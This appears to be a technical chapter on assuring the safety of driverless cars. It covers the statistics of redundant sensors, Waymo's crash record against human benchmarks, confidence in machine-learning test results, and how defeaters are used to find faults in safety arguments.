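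Werling and colleagues chose these numbers for clarity, not realism, and they assume for this first analysis that the sensors fail independently. If something, perhaps heavy spray, blinded two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the system would fail about ten times as often as estimated, but there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 encounters would include no such case. Their framework includes a separate analysis of dependent performance, and most of the saving depends on it.

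A system with a stricter target shows how much. Suppose three channels vote in the same way, and the whole system may fail at most 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If each channel has a probability *q* of failing in any hour, independently of the others, there are three pairs that could fail together:

3*q*² = 10⁻⁸, so *q* ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻⁵

Testers could demonstrate a rate of 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour for each channel with about 52,000 failure-free hours per channel, instead of 300 million hours for the whole system. But if 1% of each channel's failures affect all three channels, these shared failures occur 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is 58 times the target of 10⁻⁸. To meet the target, each channel could then fail only about once in a million hours, which would take 3 million failure-free hours to demonstrate.

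This is still 100 times less testing than the whole system would need, but the team also has to show that no more than 1% of failures are shared. By the failure-free rule, that takes about 300 channel failures, none of them shared. Three channels that each fail once in a million hours would take 100 million hours to produce that many. The team could collect failures faster in fog or in a simulator if it could argue that the shared proportion is the same in ordinary driving. Otherwise it has to rely on engineering reasons, such as the different physics of radar and cameras.

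### Waymo's record

Waymo is the only operator of driverless cars that has published enough mileage for a detailed comparison with human drivers. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 crashes in which anyone was injured per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent than the benchmark, and crashes with a serious or fatal injury were 95% less frequent. The counts include crashes that other people caused.

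The reductions differ a good deal between types of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
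| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Almost half of the remaining crashes are rear-end crashes, and in most of them another vehicle probably hit the Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, independently examined an earlier part of the record. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found 13 two-vehicle rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo and 2 in which the Waymo hit the other vehicle.

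The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. If that benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, although its size remains uncertain.

Teoh and colleagues had less data, about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, whereas Waymo has to report even light contact. The researchers therefore read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes for driverless Waymos, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

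For single crash types, the intervals are often too wide to be informative. Waymos had three crashes with cyclists, which is 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. The newer data suggest the true ratio is well below 1.

### What the benchmark does to the result

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates. It counts passenger vehicles on the types of road its service uses, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police. On that estimate, leaving out the adjustment would lower the reduction from 82% to about 74%.

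Location can matter more, as in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles and Teoh and colleagues at IIHS calculated only 1.27 from police reports. In Phoenix the figures are 1.95 and 1.33, and dividing 1.33 by 0.68 removes almost the whole difference. The same correction in San Francisco gives only 1.87. The rest of the gap there probably comes from geography, since IIHS averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to its busier parts. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes in its own comparison and 76% fewer in IIHS's. A safety case that quotes a single percentage should explain where the benchmark came from.

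*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the more general point that dividing crashes by miles is better than comparing raw counts, but valid only if the benchmark, geography and operating conditions match. Waymo can't match all of them. Crash rates are higher late at night, for example, but the official mileage figures don't distinguish between times of day.

### Criticisms and replies

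Empty cars lower the share of driverless crashes that involve an injury, because they have no occupants to injure. About half of the driverless Waymos in the crashes that IIHS counted were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of several companies' driverless cars with crashes of human-driven cars, and found that 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones involved an injury. When only occupied driverless cars were counted, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag point is stronger, because crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

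Others object that human drivers are a low standard. A Streetsblog USA (2026) headline about the IIHS study called it "way too low". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that having a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a car "safe". Waymo answers that it is measuring its service's effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

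A comparison with newer cars partly answers the objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven cars with driver assistance. Waymo's better equipment therefore explains little of the difference. But people also drive those newer cars drunk or distracted, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo would do against the competent and careful driver described in the UN rules.

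Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, objects that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars now on the road may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*). Waymo says that researchers studying safety technology commonly pool data from different versions and even different manufacturers. It evaluates each new release separately before deployment and doesn't present the crash record as proof that a release is safe enough. This reply is fair, but it means that a safety case for the next release needs evidence beyond the crash record.

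### Average harm and particular dangers

The record is strong evidence that Waymo's service, as it operated on the streets of these cities, caused much less harm per mile than average human driving there. Two groups with different methods and incentives reached the same conclusion. This is good evidence of what the acceptance principles call a positive risk balance, compared with ordinary drivers.

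The evidence on deaths is less certain. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so the failure-free rule would require about 136 million miles without one. Waymo's cars have driven twice that distance, but a test that allowed two fatal crashes, regardless of fault, would require about 286 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result and doesn't report a separate fatality rate.

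A low average can also hide a specific defect. Suppose the software had a flaw that made the car hit and seriously injure someone in a situation that occurs once in 100 million miles. The flaw would nearly double Waymo's rate of serious crashes, yet the rate would still be about 90% below the human benchmark. There would be a 7% chance that the situation had not occurred in 271 million miles. Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as the drives into closed roadworks that led California to bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

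The record also doesn't automatically extend to other roads. The comparison excludes freeways, and the five cities have hardly any snow. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies. Those companies mostly don't publish their mileage, so, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it is impossible to know how often their cars crash.

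A large fleet can quickly collect evidence about new software once the release is on the road. Waymo's cars drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, or roughly 3.5 million a week. Under the failure-free rule, about 14 million miles without a serious crash would show that a release is better than the human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. If the whole fleet used the release, this would take about four weeks, but the public would bear the risk during that time.

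A gradual release limits that risk. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small deployment provides the evidence for a larger one. Other methods reuse evidence from the previous version, assuming that the change improved the software. That assumption needs its own support, because a short test against the human benchmark can easily fail to detect that the software got worse. A release with three times the serious-crash rate of its predecessor would have about a 60% chance of driving those 14 million miles without a serious crash.

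## How much confidence a machine-learning test result deserves

Much of the evidence on whether a pedestrian detector is ready for public roads comes from recorded images in which people have already marked the pedestrians. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti give an example in which a learned component passes 39,800 tests and fails 200, a recall of 99.5% against a target of 98%. When they allow for weaknesses in the test data, the recall falls to 98.76% and its lower 95% bound falls below the target.

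### What a single score leaves out

A detector that finds 199 of 200 pedestrians also has a recall of 99.5%, but with so few tests, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 97.3% to 99.9%. With 40,000 tests, the 95% interval narrows to 99.4–99.6%, so sample size is not the problem in this example.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem. In a check of 1,000 labels, 3 were wrong. At that rate, about 120 of the 40,000 labels are wrong, which is large compared with the 200 recorded failures. Recall would be 99.2% (320 failures) if every wrong label hid a failure, and 99.8% (80 failures) if every wrong label made a correct answer look like a failure. Neither figure accounts for pedestrians the labellers overlooked, because recall counts only labelled pedestrians.

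The test images may also differ from the streets where the car will drive. In the example, the data supplier states that the images are 99.5% representative but offers no support for this. The meaning of the number is unclear, but it could mean that the mix of conditions in the data overlaps by 99.5% with the mix on the road. If the detector performs as well on the road as in the test within each condition, its overall recall on the road could then differ from the test result by at most half a percentage point. In the earlier low-sun example, where low sun made up 2% of the test images and 20% of the encounters, the overlap was 82%.

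Recall also doesn't measure calibration. Many detectors attach a score to each detection, and the scores are well calibrated if, for instance, 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Two detectors can find the same pedestrians even if one produces nearly meaningless scores. This matters when other software uses the score, perhaps to choose between slowing down and braking hard.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

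Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, is a way of calculating with probabilities that keeps a separate account of ignorance. An opinion about a claim consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, (*b*, *d*, *u*, *a*). Belief *b* is the weight of evidence for the claim, disbelief *d* is the weight against it, and uncertainty *u* is the weight that the evidence leaves uncommitted:

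*b* + *d* + *u* = 1

The base rate *a* is the probability that someone would give the claim without any evidence, often 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. It determines how much of the uncertainty counts in the claim's favour:

expected value = *b* + *a* × *u*

Someone who knows nothing about a detector has the opinion (0, 0, 1, 0.5), while someone who has seen it succeed in exactly half of a million tests has an opinion very close to (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5). Both expect it to succeed half the time, but ten new tests could change the first person's estimate considerably and would hardly affect the second's.

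Engineers can turn *r* passes and *s* failures into an opinion with three fractions:

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + *W*), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + *W*), *u* = *W*/(*r* + *s* + *W*)

*W* is a constant, usually 2. With a base rate of 0.5, a *W* of 2 has the same effect on the expected value as adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to the results. The 40,000 tests give a belief of 0.99495, a disbelief of 0.00500 and an uncertainty of 0.00005.

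Each opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible recall is. Its two parameters are *r* + *aW* and *s* + (1 − *a*)*W*. The curve narrows as evidence accumulates, and engineers can read a 95% interval from it.

### What doubts about the data do to the result

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, treat a test result as primary evidence, and information about the quality of the model or data as secondary evidence. They combine the two by "trust discounting", which subjective logic also uses for opinions that pass from one person to another. If *bₜ* is the belief that the data are sound, the adjusted opinion is:

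*b′* = *bₜ* × *b*

*d′* = *bₜ* × *d*

*u′* = 1 − *b′* − *d′*

Doubtful data therefore weaken the evidence that a component works and also the evidence that it fails. Whatever they lose becomes uncertainty.

In the 99.5% example, 997 correct labels and 3 wrong ones give a belief of 0.995 in the labels. The supplier's claim comes without counts. Trust discounting reproduces the published 98.76% if the claim is given a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01, which together have an expected value of 99.5%.

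| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Test results and label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Test results, label check and supplier's claim | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

The component may well meet the 98% target, but the team can't yet show that it does. Multiplying the three rates of 99.5%, 99.7% and 99.5% would give a similar recall, about 98.7%, but no interval, so the team wouldn't see that the true recall could be below 98%.

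The last opinion is as uncertain as one based on a test with about 131 images. Adding images wouldn't help much, because with 1% uncertainty about the data, even a test with 40 million images provides no more evidence than 198 images would.

The result depends heavily on the number chosen for the supplier's claim. An assessor who gave it a belief of 0.9, which does not seem too low for an unsupported claim, would get an expected recall of 94.3%. Better evidence than the supplier's claim would improve the result only slightly, because the rule converts both known problems and missing information into uncertainty. If the team audited 1,000 images for representativeness and found 5 problems, the expected recall would be 98.9% and the lower end of the interval would be 96.9%.

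Herd and Burton tried the method on a network that recognises German traffic signs. It recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. With so few signs, the 95% interval for recall was 95.6% to 99.1%, and accounting for the calibration of the network's scores lowered the bottom of the interval to 94%. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. For a prediction of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the prediction is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. They then varied how much of the specified domain the data covered, and at 90% coverage the bottom of the interval fell to 70%.

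The adjustment for calibration is hard to justify. Herd and Burton reason that bad calibration can lead to misclassifications and so distort recall, but the ten failures already include any construction signs that the network missed for this reason. The adjustment for coverage makes more sense because a test can't reveal failures in conditions it left out. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further studies must establish how well these intervals describe the real statistical uncertainty.

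### Putting the confidence into a contract

Burton and Herd's contract for a learned model requires a guarantee to hold for a minimum share of the inputs that meet its assumptions. Since nobody can measure that share exactly, a team also has to state how confident it must be. For a pedestrian detector, the contract could contain:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | The detector finds the pedestrian |
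| Target | Recall of at least 98% |
| Assumptions | The camera works normally, and the light and weather are within the ODD |
| Confidence | At least 95% |

The last opinion in the 99.5% example gives a probability of about 82% that the recall is at least 98%, so the team hasn't fulfilled this contract. To raise the lower end of the interval to 98%, the team would need a belief of about 0.999 that the data are representative. Reaching that belief takes about 2,000 checks without a problem, according to the counting formula.

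Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, use subjective logic to evaluate such requirements. They also note that it is often unclear how to choose the target values.

The assumptions may also turn out to be false. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, therefore divide the argument into a sufficiency claim, that the guarantee holds when the assumptions do, and a resilience claim, that the system stays safe when they don't. In ordinary probability, with *G* for the guarantee and *A* for the assumptions:

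P(*G*) = P(*A*) × P(*G* | *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*G* | not *A*)

Their example is again a traffic-sign network, which recognises 500 of 510 construction signs. They have no measurements for the assumptions about the camera and the weather, so they start from a verbal judgement, "very likely true with high confidence". Subjective logic has a scheme for converting such phrases into numbers, which here gives a belief of 0.874, a disbelief of 0.051 and an uncertainty of 0.075. They assume complete ignorance about resilience, (0, 0, 1). Combining these opinions gives an expected value of 98% for the guarantee, with a lower bound of 89.6%.

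The 98% looks too high. The three expected values in their example are 0.911 for the assumptions, 0.979 for the guarantee when they hold and 0.5 when they don't. Ordinary probability gives:

0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 ≈ 93.6%

The difference apparently arises because subjective logic replaces the missing information about resilience with a new base rate, calculated from the cases in which the assumptions hold. As a result, even when nothing is known about what happens if the camera fails, the expected value is about as high as if the camera never failed. The lower bound does reflect this lack of knowledge, so a safety case that uses this method should report the lower bound as well as the expected value.

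### Performance in fog

A test set can represent the ODD well and still give a misleading average. *CUBICS* presents a framework in which engineers divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and maintain a separate opinion about a component's performance in each. The evidence for each opinion can come from tests or from shadow mode, in which the component runs in a car without influencing how it drives.

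The framework also allows for doubt about which situation the car is in. If there is an 80% probability that it is raining when the detector misses someone, the miss counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates came close to the true rates after 5,000 trials, and remained more uncertain for rare situations. The more informative experiment used a standard object detector, YOLOv12, and a public collection of driving images from Berkeley. Its results for people were:

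| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

The overall recall is almost the same as the recall on clear days, so it does not reveal the problem in fog. *CUBICS* places fog at dawn or dusk among the situations in which recall appears adequate but needs more testing. This is too generous, because even with so little data, the 95% interval extends only from about 10% to 44%. The interval may be too narrow, since several of the 22 people could have appeared in the same image and therefore in the same fog. Still, *CUBICS* reasonably suggests either collecting more data in such conditions or not using the detector in them.

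Engineers can recombine the separate opinions, weighting each situation by how often it occurs. This gives the same overall recall as pooling all the results, 65.3%, but with about 21 times the uncertainty. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how common each situation is.

For very rare situations, only the uncertainty in the opinion is useful. The test images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A conventional calculation gives a recall of 0%, while the framework gives 33% with an uncertainty of 67%. The 33% mostly reflects the base rate of 0.5, so an engineer should take it as a sign that more data is needed.

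Recording test results under the wrong weather is more dangerous than *CUBICS* suggests. In one experiment, *CUBICS* deliberately assigned some of the results from clear days to other situations and concluded that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and don't produce false confidence. But if just 1% of the results from clear days were recorded under fog at dawn or dusk, they would add about 28 people found and 15 missed to the 5 and 17 already there. By the framework's own formulas, the expected recall in fog would double to 51% and the uncertainty would fall from 8.3% to 3.0%, so the estimate would be wrong but look better supported.

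*CUBICS* acknowledges other limits. A realistic ODD with dozens of conditions would leave many situations with hardly any data. The framework gives old and new results equal weight even if performance has changed. Like recall, it counts every missed person equally, wherever they are. It also can't reveal the effect of conditions that nobody included.

### The NASA critique and a reply

Subjective logic is one of many methods proposed for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed a number of these methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They found that proponents usually supported a method with an example in which it gave a plausible answer, and rarely with a controlled experiment or a historical study. They showed that the methods can also give implausible answers, and recommended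 further validation before anyone uses the results to decide whether a critical system is ready.

The review predates the traffic-sign studies and *CUBICS*, but its criticism still applies to them. For example, the expected value in the traffic-sign contract barely changes when nothing is known about what happens if the assumptions fail. Herd and colleagues accept that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it computes, and they want engineers to identify doubts about the evidence and include them in the argument.

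In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) defend a more limited use of numbers. They point out that words, like numbers, can mislead. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

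In Assurance 2.0, a method for building and reviewing safety arguments, assessors first decide whether the argument is logically sound and then look for defeaters, which are reasons it might be wrong. They assign probabilities only after these steps, to represent their own confidence in each claim, so a high probability can't compensate for a missing step in the reasoning. Assessors use the probabilities to compare parts of the argument and decide where more evidence would be worth gathering.

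Before assigning a probability, assessors examine whether the evidence can distinguish a true claim from a false one. One measure compares the probability of seeing evidence *E* if claim *C* is true with its probability if *C* is false:

log [ P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) ]

A good result at noon provides almost no support for the claim that a detector works in low sun, because the two probabilities are nearly equal and the logarithm of their ratio is close to zero.

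Bloomfield and Rushby have also changed how they combine probabilities. They used to multiply the confidence in all the claims that supported a conclusion, or add up the doubts about them. For an argument that rests on 100 independent claims, each with 99% confidence, multiplying gives an overall confidence of 37% and adding the doubts gives zero. They no longer recommend these calculations for general use, because the results are always very low and barely reflect how the argument works.

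The new method depends on why the argument contains several claims. Two claims may cover different circumstances, or they may address the same concern in different ways. As an invented example of the second case, suppose that testing has a 90% chance of ruling out a particular software defect and automated code analysis has an 80% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that neither rules it out is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the combined confidence is 98%. Multiplying the two confidences would give 72%, wrongly implying that the second check made the software less trustworthy. If the assessors don't know how the two checks are related, they can still claim 90%, because adding the analysis doesn't invalidate the test result.

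Bloomfield and Rushby show that their method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This is an improvement, but it doesn't establish that arguments with a calculated confidence of 98% are right about 98% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the probabilities as subjective judgements, preferably reached by consensus among the assessors, so the results can be only as good as those judgements.

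Checking soundness first would probably make the most difference to the supplier's claim in the 99.5% example. In subjective logic, an engineer can enter the claim as 0.99 and continue calculating. Assurance 2.0 also lets assessors assign a probability to an assumption, but the argument must be strong enough that no credible new information would change the assessment. If the assessors looked at the supplier's images, they might find that hardly any contain low sun, which would immediately change the assessment. They should therefore ask how the supplier arrived at 99.5% before they calculate anything.

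## Looking for faults in the safety argument

An assessor who asks how the data supplier arrived at 99.5% has raised a defeater, a reason to doubt part of the argument. People who build a safety case tend to notice whatever supports it (confirmation bias), and basic GSN has no special place to write an objection. Several methods therefore make doubts part of the safety case itself, so the team has to answer them and a reviewer can check the answers.

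### Three kinds of defeater

*Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) sorts defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim may be false. For example, a valve that is claimed to open will not open if it is stuck. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, all the tests passed, but the engineers tested a different version from the one they deployed. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim may not follow even if the evidence is sound. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) has only rebutting and undercutting defeaters, and counts weak evidence as undercutting.

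Suppose a team claims that its pedestrian detector performs equally well throughout its ODD. Nobody can refute this until the team defines "equally well", so it specifies that recall in every combination of light, weather and road surface is at most two percentage points below the overall 99%. As evidence, it reports recall for each kind of light, each kind of weather and each road surface, and every figure is within the limit.

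| Kind | Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The detector misses more pedestrians in low sun | Enough results in low sun to show that recall there is above 97% |
| Undermining | Glare made the labellers overlook pedestrians too | New labels made with a sensor that glare affects much less |
| Undercutting | Good recall in low sun and good recall on wet roads don't guarantee good recall when low sun reflects off a wet road | Results for the combination, or proof that it can't occur in the ODD |

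If the detector found about 100 different pedestrians in low sun without missing any, the failure-free rule would let the team reject the rebutting defeater with 95% confidence. If the detector misses too many, the defeater stands, and the team has to retrain the detector, remove low sun from the ODD or withdraw the claim.

Errors in the labels could change that result. Suppose the detector found 396 of 400 labelled pedestrians in low sun, a recall of 99%. The team then checks the images against lidar, which measures distances with its own laser pulses, and finds 20 pedestrians the labels had missed, of whom the detector had found 5. Recall drops to 401 out of 420, or 95.5%, so investigating a doubt about the evidence has produced evidence against the claim.

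The undercutting defeater can be true even if every number in the team's report is correct. Of 1,000 pedestrians in low sun, perhaps 950 were on dry roads, where the detector found 945, and 50 were on wet roads, where it found 40. Recall in low sun is then 98.5%, comfortably within the limit, and recall on wet roads may look just as good, but recall in low sun on wet roads is 80%.

The objections to Waymo's crash record, which concern empty cars and changing software, are also undercutting defeaters. The critics accept the crash counts, so more mileage of the same kind would answer neither objection.

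### Building confidence by elimination

In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein turned this idea into eliminative argumentation, in which confidence in a claim grows as the team rules out reasons to doubt it.

The team states a claim and lists the defeaters that would rebut it. It counters each defeater with evidence, or with a further claim that needs its own evidence, and then looks for reasons to distrust that evidence. It also writes down the inference rule it relies on, usually "if all these doubts are resolved, the claim is true", and looks for reasons why the rule might fail. The team marks the end of each branch "OK" if it accepts the evidence without further doubt, or "residual" if it has decided to accept a remaining doubt. The standard for inference rules is stricter. According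 to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), a rule is "OK" only if its premise is logically equivalent to its conclusion.

Diemert and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow. One defeater is that the air may be too dry. They counter it with a storm over the Pacific, but the wind could change or the storm could miss the city. They have evidence against both possibilities but also a reason to doubt each piece of evidence, and these two doubts stay in the diagram as residual. Another defeater is that it may not get cold enough, and they accept the evidence against this one without raising further doubts. A reader can see that the forecast is weaker on moisture than on temperature.

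The notation can also show evidence that doesn't exist yet. In another example from Diemert and colleagues, the doubt is that a sorting routine contains a defect. Code inspection and tests together give moderate confidence that it doesn't. A mathematical proof would raise this confidence to high, but the proof is still marked as unavailable. These levels are judgements, and Diemert and colleagues leave open how to calculate the effect of several residual doubts on the claim above them.

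The reasoning has this form, where *D*₁ to *Dₙ* are the listed defeaters:

if the system is unsafe, then *D*₁ or *D*₂ or … or *Dₙ* is true

*D*₁, *D*₂, …, *Dₙ* are all false

therefore the system is not unsafe

The argument depends on its top line, which holds only if the list of defeaters is complete. Teams usually know only that each listed defeater would make the system unsafe if it were true, so ruling them all out does not rule out unlisted causes. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) identify concluding that the system is safe on this basis as the fallacy of denying the antecedent, and note that the step becomes valid if the list is equivalent to the claim it is meant to refute.

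### Challenges in GSN

Teams that already use GSN can add doubts with its dialectic extension. A special arrow marks one element as a challenge to another, or to the link between two others. If a further challenge to that challenge succeeds, a large cross marks the original challenge as defeated.

In a worked example from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), a team argues that it has identified all threats to a system because it held a structured brainstorm with keywords and recorded every threat in a register. One challenge is that a structured brainstorm is not a good approach, and the team defeats it by citing standards that recommend brainstorms. Another challenge is a threat missing from the register, which the team defeats by showing that the threat isn't realistic where the system operates.

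Both answers are weaker than the crosses make them look. Standards may recommend the method, but this team could still have used it badly. The missing threat may well be unrealistic, but the team should have raised it in the brainstorm and then dismissed it, so its absence is some evidence that other threats are missing too. A diagram of challenges lets a reader see these weaknesses, but it doesn't prevent a team from accepting a poor answer.

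Once the team has repaired the argument, the challenges clutter the diagram, but removing them would erase the record of each challenge and why the team rejected it. The working group suggests keeping them in a separate side-argument. It also admits that public examples of real use are scarce.

### Stricter rules in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 starts from a positive argument and uses defeaters to attack it. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that the lower claims guarantee the one above. If a team argues hazard by hazard, it must therefore add and support a side-claim that it has found all the hazards. While that support is missing, the team can insert a visible placeholder that marks the gap until somebody fills it.

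Another way to find defeaters is to ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. In their example, testers rely on an oracle, a procedure that decides whether a test result is correct. The testers validated the oracle on the previous version of the system, and the requirements have changed slightly since. Without knowing how the changes affect the oracle, the testers would expect the same validation results whether or not it works for the new version. The good results are therefore not evidence that it does, a defeater that is easy to miss without considering the opposite claim.

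A doubt in Assurance 2.0 can begin as "I think there is something wrong here". Once somebody investigates, it becomes a defeater with its own small argument. The claim it attacks counts as *unsupported* until then, and also if the investigation confirms the doubt. The claim doesn't count as false, because a flaw in a safety argument doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. If the team refutes the defeater, the claim recovers its previous status and the exchange stays in the file as commentary. An exact defeater states the precise opposite of a claim, so refuting it shows that the claim is true. This lets a team build an eliminative argument inside a positive one.

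Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby illustrate the process with a newly installed lamp. The electrician argues that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine, and that nothing else matters. A defeater for this last side-claim is that the lamp works now but may soon fail. The bulb is a long-lasting LED, which refutes the doubt about the bulb, but nobody has checked how long the switch or the wiring will last. The claim therefore remains unsupported, and the electrician has to revise it to say how long the lamp should last. The defeater has revealed a missing requirement that more tests of the lamp that day would not have found.

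If the team confirms a defeater, it must either change the argument, and perhaps the system, or accept the defeater as a residual risk. A change to the system might be a runtime monitor that detects the dangerous condition. To accept the risk, the team must write down why its likelihood and consequences are tolerable. The logic then treats the accepted defeater as false, just as it treats a refuted one. The status of the top claim therefore doesn't show whether defeaters were refuted or accepted, so the list of accepted risks has to accompany it.

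Teams can go further and write a counter-case, a complete safety argument for the opposite of the top claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues wrote for Dstl, recommends counter-cases as a way to find doubts. For the pedestrian detector, a team writing a counter-case would try to show that recall is much worse somewhere in the ODD. They need only one bad combination of conditions, so they would start with the rare and difficult ones, whereas the team arguing that the detector is safe had every reason to report averages.

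### Checking context, evidence and inference

Burton and Herd apply a more methodical search to machine learning, building on an approach that Hawkins and others proposed in 2011. They question every piece of context and evidence and every inference in the argument. For each, the team must give reasons to believe it, identify the remaining uncertainties and argue that these are too small to matter.

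For example, a car might have a component that flags images unlike those in the training data, so that the car can slow down when its pedestrian detector may be unreliable. The context of the safety argument includes the assumptions that such images will occur and that engineers can define them. The second assumption is doubtful because nobody has a precise definition of the familiar images. The evidence consists of experiments in which the component worked, but unfamiliar images are rare, so Burton and Herd suggest dedicated tests with synthetic or altered images. The inference is that flagging unfamiliar images makes the car safer. But if the detector mostly misses people in familiar images, the component could work flawlessly and still prevent very few accidents. Targeted experiments would have to show how often unfamiliar images occur and how many of the detector's errors they cause.

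They also grade uncertainty on four levels, taken from the economist Sheila Dow. At the first and lowest level, outcomes vary by chance. The second is uncertainty about a measured probability, the third is about whether the evidence is complete, and the fourth is about whether anyone understands how the situation works. A confidence interval deals with the first two levels. Most of the weaknesses Burton and Herd find in the pedestrian example are at the last two, where a larger test set of the same kind doesn't help.

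Their check makes it hard to skip the context, which a team looking only for false claims and bad data might not examine. They carried it out by reasoning about a typical argument, not a real safety case, so it isn't known how many faults it would find that an ordinary review would miss.

### What doubts look like in practice

Teams could search for faults faster if they knew which doubts other teams had found. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched two decades of literature for published safety arguments that included defeaters. They often found papers with partial assurance cases but no defeaters, and ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including some of their own work on small drones.

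They sorted the defeaters into seven categories. One is logical fallacies, such as concluding from two one-minute flights that a battery will last for an eight-minute flight. Another covers the operating context, including human error and stronger wind than expected. A third concerns the validity of evidence; for example, a model that predicts wind may have had no training data from around tall buildings.

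Six arguments are a small basis for a checklist, and the researchers tried the taxonomy on a drone case they were developing themselves. They acknowledge that categories drawn from past cases may miss new risks. A team working on a learned detector could usefully add entries on labels, rare combinations of conditions and correlated misses.

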